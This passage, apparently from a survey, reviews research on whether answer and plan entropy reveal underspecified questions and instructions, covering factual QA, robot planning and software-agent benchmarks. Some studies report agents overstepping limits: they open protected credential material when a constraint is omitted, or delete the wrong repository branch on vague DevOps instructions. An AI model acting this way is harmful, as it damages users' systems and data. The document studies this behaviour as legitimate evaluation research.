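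When a requirement is deliberately ambiguous, evaluators can identify a model's choice without relying on disagreement among its programs. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* describes a benchmark that inserts a known choice into each task and supplies a reference program for each of the two options. Comparing the model's programs with the two references shows which option it chose, even if all its programs agree. This works only because the benchmark's designers already know what the requirement leaves open.

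## Questions whose range of right answers is known

Researchers can often know how much a good model's answers to a factual question should vary. They didn't know this for the programs in the programming experiments, although they knew the original reading of each requirement. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin, so a model that knows the answer should have an entropy of 0. A request for one component of the fire triangle has three right answers (heat, fuel and oxygen). A model that picks evenly among them has an entropy of 1.58 bits, even though all its answers are right.

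Unlike these questions, plans have no known set of right answers. The components of the fire triangle are the same whoever asks, but which dinners are acceptable depends on the manager. A model that doesn't know a fact will often guess differently each time, whereas almost any model can write a sensible plan for a dinner. Gaps in knowledge therefore probably add less to the entropy of plans than to the entropy of factual answers, and free choice of means probably adds more.

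### Answer probabilities from Wikipedia

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, built two sets of questions, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, that give a probability for each right answer. They started from two existing collections of questions with several answers and processed each question in four steps:

1. A language model rewords the question to ask for one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
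2. A search of English Wikipedia finds passages that contain both a keyword from the question and one of the right answers.
3. Another language model checks that each passage states the fact. A passage that mentions Steve Jobs and Apple may not say that Jobs founded the company.
4. Each answer's share of the confirmed passages becomes its probability.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the entropy is almost the maximum of 1.58 bits. For "one princess in Frozen", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 0.91 bits. The 468 questions in MAQA* have an average entropy of 1.60 bits, and the 2,553 in AmbigQA* average 0.92 bits. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar probabilities.

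It's debatable whether a model should have these probabilities. They measure how often Wikipedia mentions a fact, but "Anna" is as good an answer as "Elsa". Tomov and colleagues argue that a model trained on enough such text should approach these frequencies, but concede that nobody has shown this. For the dinner request, we could similarly count how often people write about restaurants and caterers, but those counts would be weak evidence of what this manager wants.

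The rewording also matters because a question that asks for "one component" is clear and any of the three is a right answer, so the variety in its answers resembles a free choice of means. Tomov and colleagues deliberately leave out underspecified questions because a clarification can resolve them.

### Why the model's answers cannot reveal its errors

Let p* be the correct distribution over answers and p the model's own. The average surprise of the right answers, measured with the model's probabilities, splits into two parts:

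−Σ p* log₂ p = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) measures the variety of right answers that the question itself allows. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the correct one, which Tomov and colleagues define as the model's error.

If only one answer is right, H(p*) is 0 and the error is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. High entropy then guarantees a large error. For example, a model that splits its answers evenly between insulin and cortisol has an entropy of 1 bit, and its error is at least 1 bit whichever answer is right, because neither has a probability above one half.

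Low entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the model may put most of its probability on a wrong one. But a model with low average error can't do this often. If it puts 99% on a wrong answer, the right one has at most 1%, and the error is at least 6.6 bits. A model whose average error is 0.5 bits can therefore make such mistakes on at most about 7.5% of questions.

This reassurance fails when the model is bad at the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than right ones only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each question had a right answer, but the model had learned the misconception and repeated it consistently.

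When a question has several right answers, we can't infer even a good model's errors from its entropy. For example, if we know only that a model answers "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" a third of the time each, we can't tell whether any of those answers are wrong.

- If the question accepts all three equally, p* is the same as p and the error is 0.
- If only "oxygen" is right, the error is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

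The model's distribution p is the same in both cases, so neither entropy nor any other quantity calculated from p can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this for every p. The correct distribution might be p itself, or it might put all the probability on the answer that p makes least likely, in which case the error is at least log₂ K for K possible answers.

To interpret a model's entropy on a question, we need to know how much variety is correct. If we knew that a question had three equally good answers, we could treat low entropy as a sign of error and high entropy as a sign of a good model. For an instruction, however, the correct amount of variety is roughly what plan entropy is supposed to measure.

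### Error detection and ambiguity detection

Tomov and colleagues tested existing methods on three models, each before and after post-training. They scored each method by the probability that, of two questions chosen at random, the one with the higher estimated uncertainty also has the larger error; random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
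| Semantic entropy, 30 samples | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |
| Disagreement among three models | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |
| Small neural network trained on the model's internal state | 69–80% | 56–64% | 61–62% |

The scores of all three methods fell most of the way to chance. On the questions with the greatest variety, many methods ranked errors backwards. Larger models did not help. Semantic entropy scored 69% on MAQA* with the smallest version of Gemma 3 and 52% with the largest, although the largest did much better on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often doesn't know any of the right answers, so its scattered answers indicate error.

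Part of the fall comes from the definition of error. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, but its distribution is far from the one in Wikipedia. If we give the two answers it never gives a probability of 1% each, as Tomov and colleagues do, its error is about 2.7 bits.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this problem by accepting any of the listed answers as correct. They still found that uncertainty scores predicted errors less well on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. However, they cite Yang, Yoo and Lee (2025), who found that entropy remained a robust guide to a model's uncertainty on questions with many answers. In that study the models had to list all the right answers at once, so the variety was within each response and the responses disagreed less with one another.

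The near-chance scores are not evidence against plan entropy as a measure of how much an instruction leaves open, because they don't test whether entropy identifies open questions. A perfect model, whose p equals p* on every question, would have entropy that matched the variety of right answers perfectly. But nobody could use that entropy to find errors, because the model's error would always be 0.

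In a more relevant test, Staliūnaitė and colleagues took ten answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and checked how often an ambiguous question had higher semantic entropy than an unambiguous one. It did 54% of the time on AmbigQA, where people had labelled the questions, and 56% of the time on TriviaQA, where a language model had labelled them. On a small set of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, the figure was 50%.

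The entropy of a model's answers can be a poor measure of a question's ambiguity. One of the ambiguous questions asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite on the continents but mafic rock under the oceans. A model that always answers "granite" has zero entropy on this question. The same model may have high entropy on a clear question about something it never learned, because its answers vary.

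A classifier trained on Llama's internal states did better on AmbigQA, at 71% to 73%, so those states contained some information about ambiguity that the spread of the model's answers did not show. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled questions. Its advantage largely disappeared on TriviaQA.

### One question in three versions

MAQA* has questions with several right answers but none with missing information. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compare the two directly in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 triplets of questions, each with a clear version, a version with several right answers and a version missing some key context. The rows below show an example of each version, taken from different topics.

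| Version | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Which club first won the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup? | Juventus |
| Several right answers | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | Either faction |
| Context removed | Which club first won all three of those UEFA tournaments? | Ask which tournaments |

GPT-5 wrote the versions and graduate students checked them. Removing context was hard to automate because GPT-5 tended to write either empty questions, such as "Who said that?", or questions that still revealed too much. The students edited 218 of its 592 attempts and rejected another 26.

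Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models. Their score measures how useful a method is for deciding which answers to discard. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. If we discard answers at random, accuracy among the rest stays at about 60%. If we could discard the four wrong answers first, accuracy would climb to 100%. Plotting accuracy against the share of answers discarded gives a curve for each way of discarding them, and the score compares the areas under those curves:

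score = (A_method − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A score of 1 means the method is as good as knowing exactly which answers are wrong, and 0 means it is no better than chance. The curves stop at 75% discarded because a system that rejects nearly everything is of little use.

Semantic entropy had the following scores:

| Model | Clear | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
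| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 |
| Average | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

The last column mixes clear and ambiguous questions because almost every answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong, so a set of only ambiguous questions would leave nothing to rank. To score well, a method has to assign high uncertainty to both the ambiguous questions and the clear ones the model gets wrong. More than half of the answers in the mixed set count as wrong for every model, so scores on this set aren't strictly comparable with scores on clear questions alone.

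On average, all 16 methods did worse in both harder settings. That includes asking the model how confident it is. For GPT-4.1, this was by far the best method on clear questions, with a score of 0.855, but its score fell to about 0.3 in both harder settings.

Models varied widely around the average. On questions with several right answers, semantic entropy's score fell by about two-thirds for Llama-3.3-70B and by more than 40% for GPT-4.1, the two strongest models, but did not fall for Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the pattern in Gemma 3. GPT-4.1 answered 92% of these questions correctly, so when its answers varied, they were usually all right.

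### Too much entropy and too little

Goloburda and colleagues find that the two kinds of question cause opposite failures. When a question has several right answers, a model can look more uncertain than it is. If a model knows eight desert animals and names each equally often, the entropy of its answers is 3 bits, even though every answer is right. In their plots for Gemma, correct answers to questions with several right answers had higher uncertainty scores than correct answers to clear questions, and their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers.

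Missing context often has the reverse effect. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered as if the question were clear, so their uncertainty was lower than when they got a clear question wrong. Post-training may be one cause of this early commitment. In the formula that separates readings from means, free choice still contributes all its bits, but doubt about the reading contributes few.

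Removing context may have raised entropy somewhat, as ambiguity did for programs. The finding that entropy was lower than for wrong answers shows only that any increase was smaller than the one ignorance causes.

Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two asked about 3.5% and 0.7% of the time. These low rates also show less than they seem to, because the prompt required a one-sentence reply and included the instruction "Provide only the answer". An agent that is free to ask might do so more often.

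### Pairs of prompts in a known order

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Generation space size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) ranks prompts by how much they leave open. It uses 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more outputs than the other. The researchers sampled ten outputs per prompt from five small models and checked whether each metric gave the broader prompt the higher value.

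Their best metrics were variants of *EigenScore*, which represents each output as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that outputs with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then measures the volume the vectors cover. Like the similarity score SNNE, it uses no clusters, so it can tell ten slightly different emails from ten unrelated ones.

The ranges below show the share of pairs in the right order across the five models, for semantic entropy and for the EigenScore variant that uses the model's internal states.

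| Narrower prompt | Broader prompt | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about the moon | Write anything except a poem about the moon | 48–69% | 76–94% |
| What is the tallest mountain in Chile? | Name a mountain in Chile | 32–47% | 28–78% |
| Choose one of 2 listed items | Choose one of 10 listed items | 51–99% | 55–84% |
| Write an email about job opportunities | Write an email | 46–63% | 61–78% |

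In two other kinds of pair, tasks were joined with "or" to make a broader prompt, or with "and" to make a narrower one. Over all six kinds, semantic entropy got 48% to 58% of pairs right, depending on the model, and this version of EigenScore got 59% to 72%. Yu and colleagues counted ties as failures, which penalises any metric that often gives two prompts the same value. If a model names one mountain every time for both questions about Chile, both questions have an entropy of 0 and the pair counts as wrong.

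Semantic entropy worked almost perfectly for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the prompt listed the options. It worked worst on the factual pairs, scoring below 50% for every model. This is probably because a model's answers may vary when it is asked for the tallest mountain in Chile, but be the same famous mountain each time when any mountain will do. The narrower question then has the higher entropy. Even EigenScore got fewer than half of these pairs right for three of the five models.

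The email row is closest to the problem of ranking instructions. Each set has five versions of a task, from "Write an email" to one that specifies the topic, the type of firm, the content and the outline. Adding requirements should narrow the range of what the model can write, but semantic entropy gave the right order only about half the time.

It's unclear whether the metrics or the models are at fault. Yu and colleagues choose the best metric by assuming that a model's answers vary by roughly the right amount for the prompt. If a model names the same mountain every time, a metric that reports this accurately scores worse. They also acknowledge that the size of a model's range doesn't show what the range contains, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a factual question still has a range of the right size.

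Yu and colleagues then tried the metrics on RIFTS, a collection of 1,740 prompts from real users, labelled for whether the conversation was likely to need clarification or repair. Average semantic entropy was significantly higher for the ambiguous prompts in two of the five models, as was a version of EigenScore in all five. But a difference in averages doesn't show that a metric can classify individual prompts. When they used a cut-off to do this with Llama-3.1-8B, the best versions of EigenScore were right about 56% of the time. GPT-4o did no better when asked to judge the text of the prompt.

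Semantic entropy was better at predicting whether a model would ask a clarifying question, and the difference was significant for four of the five models. Some of this advantage probably comes from how entropy is measured, because responses that ask a question add to it, as polling the team did in the dinner example.

### What this means for ranking instructions

Suppose an office uses entropy to decide which instructions need a clarifying question. One instruction is "Pick any of these ten colours for the invitations", and another is "Book the usual place". An agent might choose each colour equally often, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. It might book the same well-known restaurant every time, which gives an entropy of 0. The agent would then ask about the colour, which the manager has left to it, but not about the restaurant.

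Together, these experiments suggest that rankings across different tasks are the least trustworthy, because tasks differ in how much variety they allow and in how much the model knows about them. Comparing versions of one instruction removes some of those differences, but semantic entropy still ordered the email prompts poorly, even though they were versions of one task. An average over many pairs can show that missing information tends to raise entropy, as it did with the Orchid programs, even if the order of any one pair is unreliable.

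All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. As newer models make fewer mistakes, high entropy should become a better sign that an instruction is underspecified, but there is no similar reason to expect low entropy to become a better sign that an instruction is clear.

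## Robots and software agents given incomplete instructions

An agent's course of action is more like a plan than a trivia answer or a short Python function is. Researchers have given robots and software agents instructions with a known piece missing to see whether the agents notice the gap, ask about it or guess.

Few of these experiments measured the spread of an agent's plans. Most recorded whether the task succeeded, and a success rate can't show whether an agent varied its plan from run to run or made the same mistake each time.

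### Deciding when a robot should ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, turned robot planning into a multiple-choice question. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works like this:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, and the system labels them A to D. It adds option E, "an option not listed here".
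2. The model picks a letter, and KnowNo reads off the probability of each letter. Using single letters avoids the problem that longer texts have lower probabilities.
3. Every option whose probability reaches a threshold goes into a *prediction set*.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and labelled the correct option in each. For a target of 80%, the threshold is roughly the probability that the model gave the correct option, or exceeded, in 320 of the 400. In symbols, the prediction set is

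C(x) = {y : f(y|x) ≥ 1 − q}

where x is the scene and the instruction, y is an option, f(y|x) is its probability and 1 − q is the threshold. If new scenarios come from the same mix as the labelled ones, then

P(correct option is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the failure rate the user accepts, here 20%.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the metal bowl 0.97, only that bowl is in the set and the robot heats it without asking. The guarantee allows this because it only limits such mistakes to 20% of all scenarios on average, and ambiguous instructions could account for nearly all of those mistakes.

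The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. If the correct option had almost no probability in more than a fifth of the labelled scenarios, the threshold would fall almost to zero and the robot would nearly always ask. In experiments with real and simulated robots, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. KnowNo uses the spread of probability over options for the next step and does not sample whole plans.

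*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) has a model write the robot's next action 15 times and directly measures how far apart the results are. Before each attempt, it changes which worked examples the prompt contains and shuffles the list of objects in the scene. Given "pick a block" and a table with three blocks, three attempts chose the yellow, the red and the blue one. CLARA turned each written action into a vector, and the distances between the three vectors were 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, an average of about 2.2. Treating each block as a separate cluster would give an entropy of 1.58 bits.

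Shuffling the list partly tests for a strong default. If the order never changed, a model that always picks the first block would pick the same block 15 times, and its entropy would be 0 even though the command did not determine the choice. Shuffling exposes this default, but it would not expose a model that always prefers red.

If the average distance is above the level that 80% of clear commands stay below, CLARA prompts the model to say whether the robot can do the task. It classifies the command as ambiguous if the answer is yes and infeasible if it is no. This check is necessary because ambiguous and infeasible commands can both make the model's outputs vary widely. "He looks tired, can you help him?" is clear for a robot that only makes food and drinks, ambiguous for a massage robot and infeasible for a cleaning robot.

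With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, unclear commands had a larger average distance than clear ones 87.0% of the time. Semantic entropy did almost as well, at 86.2%. Without the changes to the examples and the order of objects, CLARA scored 85.2%, so they helped only a little. Sorting commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible was harder, and CLARA was right 71.0% of the time with InstructGPT but only 44.7% with a small LLaMA model.

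### Pairs of clear and ambiguous kitchen tasks

Both methods either did much worse on longer tasks or were not tested on them. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. For example, a clear task tells the robot to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, while the ambiguous version says only "a mug" when the kitchen also has a glass one.

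The ambiguous tasks fall into three groups according to what the robot needs to know. In 42% of them, the missing detail is a personal preference, such as which mug to use, and the robot should ask. In 42.5%, it is common sense, such as using the toaster to toast bread. The other 15.5% concern safety, such as choosing a microwave-safe plate. In the last two groups, the robot should usually work out the answer itself, so low entropy would be a good sign if the model's default were sensible.

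Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and several other methods on four language models. One of the other methods, LofreeCP, also uses conformal prediction but doesn't need the model's probabilities. It samples answers repeatedly and combines how often each answer appears with the answers' similarity and a normalised entropy. That makes it the closest of the tested methods to plan entropy, although it too considers only the next step.

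The table shows how often the robot would ask for help.

| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| Ideal | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With every method, the robot asked about clear tasks roughly as often as it asked about someone's preferences. With GPT-4, it asked about clear tasks slightly more often.

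Comparing the ambiguous and clear versions of each task gave slightly more encouraging results. LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B put more options in the prediction set for the ambiguous version in 44% of pairs, and KnowNo did so in 40%. With GPT-4 the figures were 20% and 16%. (The paper's table contradicts the claim in its text that only LofreeCP reached 10%.) Even 44% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the clear version had the larger set.

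Another score checks whether the chosen options contain the words that describe the intended action, such as "glass" for a glass container.

| Method, with GPT-4 | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 9% | 2% | 7% | 6% |
| LofreeCP | 14% | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| One suggestion, labelled certain or uncertain | 69% | 33% | 46% | 37% |

The simplest method, which used neither probabilities nor repeated samples, performed best by a wide margin. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a model's probabilities are a poor guide to its uncertainty. They found that the models, especially GPT, gave the top option so much more probability than the rest that the prediction set usually contained only one option.

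That conclusion seems right for these models, but KnowNo's 9% on clear tasks is so low that something other than ambiguity must have gone wrong. The same method succeeded 79% of the time when Ivanova and colleagues ran it on the simpler one-step commands from its original study. LofreeCP's results suggest that replacing probabilities with repeated samples isn't enough to fix the problem. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and two of them are small.

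### What people leave unsaid

Researchers created the gaps in AmbiK's instructions with the help of language models. To learn what people omit on their own, Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 participants videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person, collecting 750 instructions.

Each step in a task has an action, an object and a destination. For one-step tasks, the instructions conveyed 95% of these details in some form and stated 89% outright. For tasks with three or more steps, they conveyed 74% and stated only 27%. For instance, people wrote "all the yellow objects" and left the reader to see which objects were yellow. Instructions for one-step tasks included as many separate actions as there were steps, but those for the longer tasks included only 21% as many. The average length rose only from 9.1 words to 15.8.

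Xu and Wu then gave instructions that omitted different kinds of details to three *robot policies*, models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The strongest, π0.5, attempted 120 simulated tasks ten times with each form of instruction. It succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instructions were complete.

| Change to the complete instruction | Fall in success, in percentage points |
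|---|---|
| Identify an object or place by how it looks or where it is | 2.8 |
| State the result instead of the action | 4.5 |
| Group several steps under one verb | 7.6 |
| Describe a whole set of objects at once | 10.4 |
| Leave out the objects and destinations | 11.1 |
| State only a wish, such as having the objects sorted | 15.2 |

The figures for grouping steps and describing sets come from the tasks that allow such wording. Those two changes remove nothing that a person would need, yet they lower the success rate almost as much as leaving out the objects and destinations. The policy also did better when given a complete set of commands one at a time. A fall in a robot's success rate is therefore a poor measure of how underspecified an instruction is, because the robot may fail on a complete instruction that is hard for it to follow.

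Xu and Wu measured only success and partial progress. Ten attempts at each instruction would have been enough to see whether the robot made the same mistake each time, but they report averages.

### Software agents with details removed

Pu and colleagues used a similar approach for LHAW, starting from long tasks that agents could already do at least in part. A language model finds the details in each task that matter most and are hardest to guess. It can then delete a detail or replace it with either a vague reference such as "the file" or a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". The released set has 285 shortened tasks covering office work in a simulated company, code repair and software tool use.

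They sorted the shortened tasks by running agents on each one several times and comparing the end states. An end state is the list of checkpoints the agent passed. The counts below are for the office tasks, before they selected the final set.

| Class | What happened over repeated runs | Tasks | Entropy of the end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No run succeeded | 146 | Zero or more |
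| Divergent | Some runs succeeded and the end states differed | 54 | Above zero |
| Benign | Every run succeeded | 15 | Zero |
| New task | Every run ended the same way, completing the shortened task but not the original | 18 | Zero |

This is the closest any of the software studies came to measuring plan entropy. It is crude because two agents that send a report to different wrong people may fail the same checkpoint and count as one cluster. Agents can also vary on tasks with no information removed, so the missing information may not explain all of the divergence.

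Entropy was zero in two of the classes. In one, with 15 tasks, the agent reliably filled the gap correctly, and in the other, with 18, it reliably did something the original author hadn't asked for. Pu and colleagues removed the 18 from their benchmark because the agent had done what the shortened instruction asked. That is sensible for testing whether agents can complete a task, but it excludes the cases where an incomplete instruction produces the same unwanted result every time.

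On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the shortened versions, and on 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. Pu and colleagues had picked only tasks on which Opus succeeded in the original version, so the fall from 100% to 47% probably overstates the effect of shortening a little. Opus still succeeded on 92% of the tasks that lacked background context, but on only 37% of those that lacked a constraint.

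Vague wording could be more harmful than removing a detail entirely. In trials with Gemini 3 Flash, phrases like "the file" often led agents to confidently make a wrong assumption, whereas removing the detail sometimes made the gap easier to notice. If an agent makes the same assumption each time, its plans could even have lower entropy under the vague instruction than under the one with the detail removed.

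Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested the risk of acting on a wrong assumption. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 task families from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. A typical task is to delete an old branch of a code repository or roll back a release. Each family has 32 versions of one instruction, which combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four about its target and two levels of potential damage. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so differences between the versions come from the wording.

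A program compares the system's state before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the right object and nothing else. The table covers five combinations of agent and model and counts only runs in which the agent acted.

| Instruction | Only the right change | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| Target least clear, such as "the old one" | 8.6% | 75.1% |
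| Action stated exactly | 50.9% | 31.9% |
| Action least clear | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Damage would stay local | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Damage could spread to shared systems | 43.0% | 37.6% |

An unclear target made the agents a little more cautious, but they still acted in 59.5% of runs at the lowest level of clarity, compared with 70.9% when the instruction named the target exactly. The potential damage barely affected whether they acted. They asked clarifying questions more often as the target became less clear, but the rate varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of all runs, and DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2%.

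Ji and colleagues measured outcomes, and their figures are consistent with very different levels of plan entropy. Suppose "the old one" could refer to any of four branches. An agent that picks one at random will choose the wrong branch 75% of the time, and its plan entropy is 2 bits. An agent that always picks the branch with the earliest date might also be wrong in 75% of tasks, but its plan entropy is 0 each time. Researchers would need to run the same instruction several times to tell the two agents apart.

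### The same violation in every run

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated each instruction in *AM-Bench*, but only three times. They took 48 tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, each making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For a task to count the lines in a file, for example, the ambiguous goal is to pick a suitable summary of the file, and the version with a missing goal just names the file. They ran five models, each with four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), for a total of 20,160 runs.

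A run succeeds if the agent completes the original task and follows all the task author's rules, including any that the instruction leaves out. The first column below gives the success rate. The other columns compare the three runs of each combination of task, model and harness.

| Version | Success | Completed the task in one or two of three runs | Broke a rule in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
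| Complete | 76.5% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 29.8% | 1.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 22.2% | 3.2% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 33.7% | 23.5% | 44.4% |
| Missing constraint | 0.0% | 19.7% | 91.5% |

Mixed results were more common with every kind of incomplete instruction than with the complete one, which gives some support to the idea that underspecification makes agents less consistent. But missing goals led to fewer mixed results than ambiguous ones, and to a much lower success rate, because the agent more often failed in all three runs.

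Instructions with a missing constraint had the lowest success rate, but almost the same consistency as complete instructions. If we cluster runs by whether the agent completed the task, a two-to-one split has 0.92 bits of entropy. The average entropy is then 0.16 bits for complete instructions and 0.18 bits for those with a missing constraint. Consistency of completion therefore hardly distinguishes the two, although every completed run with a missing constraint broke a rule.

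One of these tasks is to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The complete instruction forbids opening protected profiles or material that contains credentials, and the version with a missing constraint omits that ban. Agents given this version usually did the rest of the work properly, but they also opened the protected material.

Runs that choose different meeting times for a team dinner could fall into different clusters. But a step that appears in every plan adds nothing to the plan entropy, even if it is the most harmful step. If all ten plans charge the deposit to the manager's own card, the entropy will be the same as if none of them did.

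In the meeting example, 91.5% is a poor estimate of how often agents would break an unstated rule without encouragement. The instruction with the missing constraint also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the tool descriptions no longer warn that the material is sensitive. This wording encouraged the agents to break the rule, and a person who received the same instruction might well have opened the files too. The example is still a clear case of agents consistently doing something the instruction's author didn't want.

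The agents seldom asked about the missing constraints. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' clarifying questions. To estimate how much complete answers might have helped, they gave each run that contained a question the success rate of the complete instruction. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

None of the three software studies grouped agents' plans and calculated their entropy. Pu and colleagues compared end states, Huang and colleagues compared outcomes over three runs, and Ji and colleagues only scored what happened.

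### Asking the agent about the request

If repeated plans can agree for the wrong reason, the agent can instead assess the text of the request. Matsnev has the agent rate its *request uncertainty* before each action: 0 if the goal settles every relevant detail, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification. It then scores its confidence in the action separately, so an agent unsure which of two similar shirts to choose can report that doubt without implying that the request was incomplete.

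Matsnev tested this on shopping tasks and simulated household tasks. Half the shopping requests had details such as colour removed, and half the household requests had the object or its destination removed, as in "put a mug somewhere". The agent should ask questions only about those requests. One of the two comparison methods gives a single confidence score at each step, and the other also keeps earlier scores in the agent's memory.

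The measure is F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. A perfect agent scores 1. The table gives averages over five models, along with the score of an agent that asks about every request.

| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Single confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Single score, kept in memory | 0.21 | 0.50 |
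| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Ask every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the scores clearly beat both single-score methods, but on these figures it was no better than asking every time, partly because F1 penalizes needless questions only lightly. Measured by accuracy, asking every time would be right for 50% of requests. The separate score was right for 68% of household requests but only 49% of shopping requests.

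It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The prompt for the separate score includes instructions to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option. The other prompts include only a shorter instruction to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous. Giving the single-score agents the longer instructions might have narrowed the gap.

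Matsnev did not compare the method with plan entropy or any other measure that uses repeated samples. He ruled these out because sampling several times at every step of a long task is slow and expensive, and described them as unsuitable for commercial models whose internal workings are hidden. Expense is a fair objection to sampling at every step, since ten samples at each of 30 steps would need 300 calls to the model. But sampling ten complete plans before the agent starts would need only ten calls, and counting the clusters they form doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

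Across all the tests, including standard tasks with nothing removed, average task success fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev suggests this is because the agent has limited room for reasoning and uses some of it considering whether the request is complete. He ran each task only once, so a difference this small could be partly chance.

Having the model judge the request directly can in principle catch a gap that doesn't show up when all ten plans are identical. But the model still has to detect that something is missing, and GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests.

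## Agents repeating the same task

Agents become less consistent when an instruction lacks information, but they aren't fully consistent on complete instructions either. Several researchers have measured this remaining inconsistency by having an agent repeat one unchanged task many times, and their results give a background level for plan entropy. High entropy is evidence of a gap in the instruction only if the same agent has lower entropy on comparable complete instructions.

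Most of these studies examine what the agent did, not plans it wrote beforehand. A *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of actions in one run. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, calls the entropy over complete trajectories *trajectory entropy*. It has the same formula as plan entropy, with trajectories in place of clusters of plans.

### Ten runs of each question

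In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) used 200 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one passage. The agent could search for a document, open it or give its final answer. Four models each attempted every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs.

| Model | Correct | Distinct action sequences in ten runs | Correct with at most 2 sequences | Correct with 4 or more |
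|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

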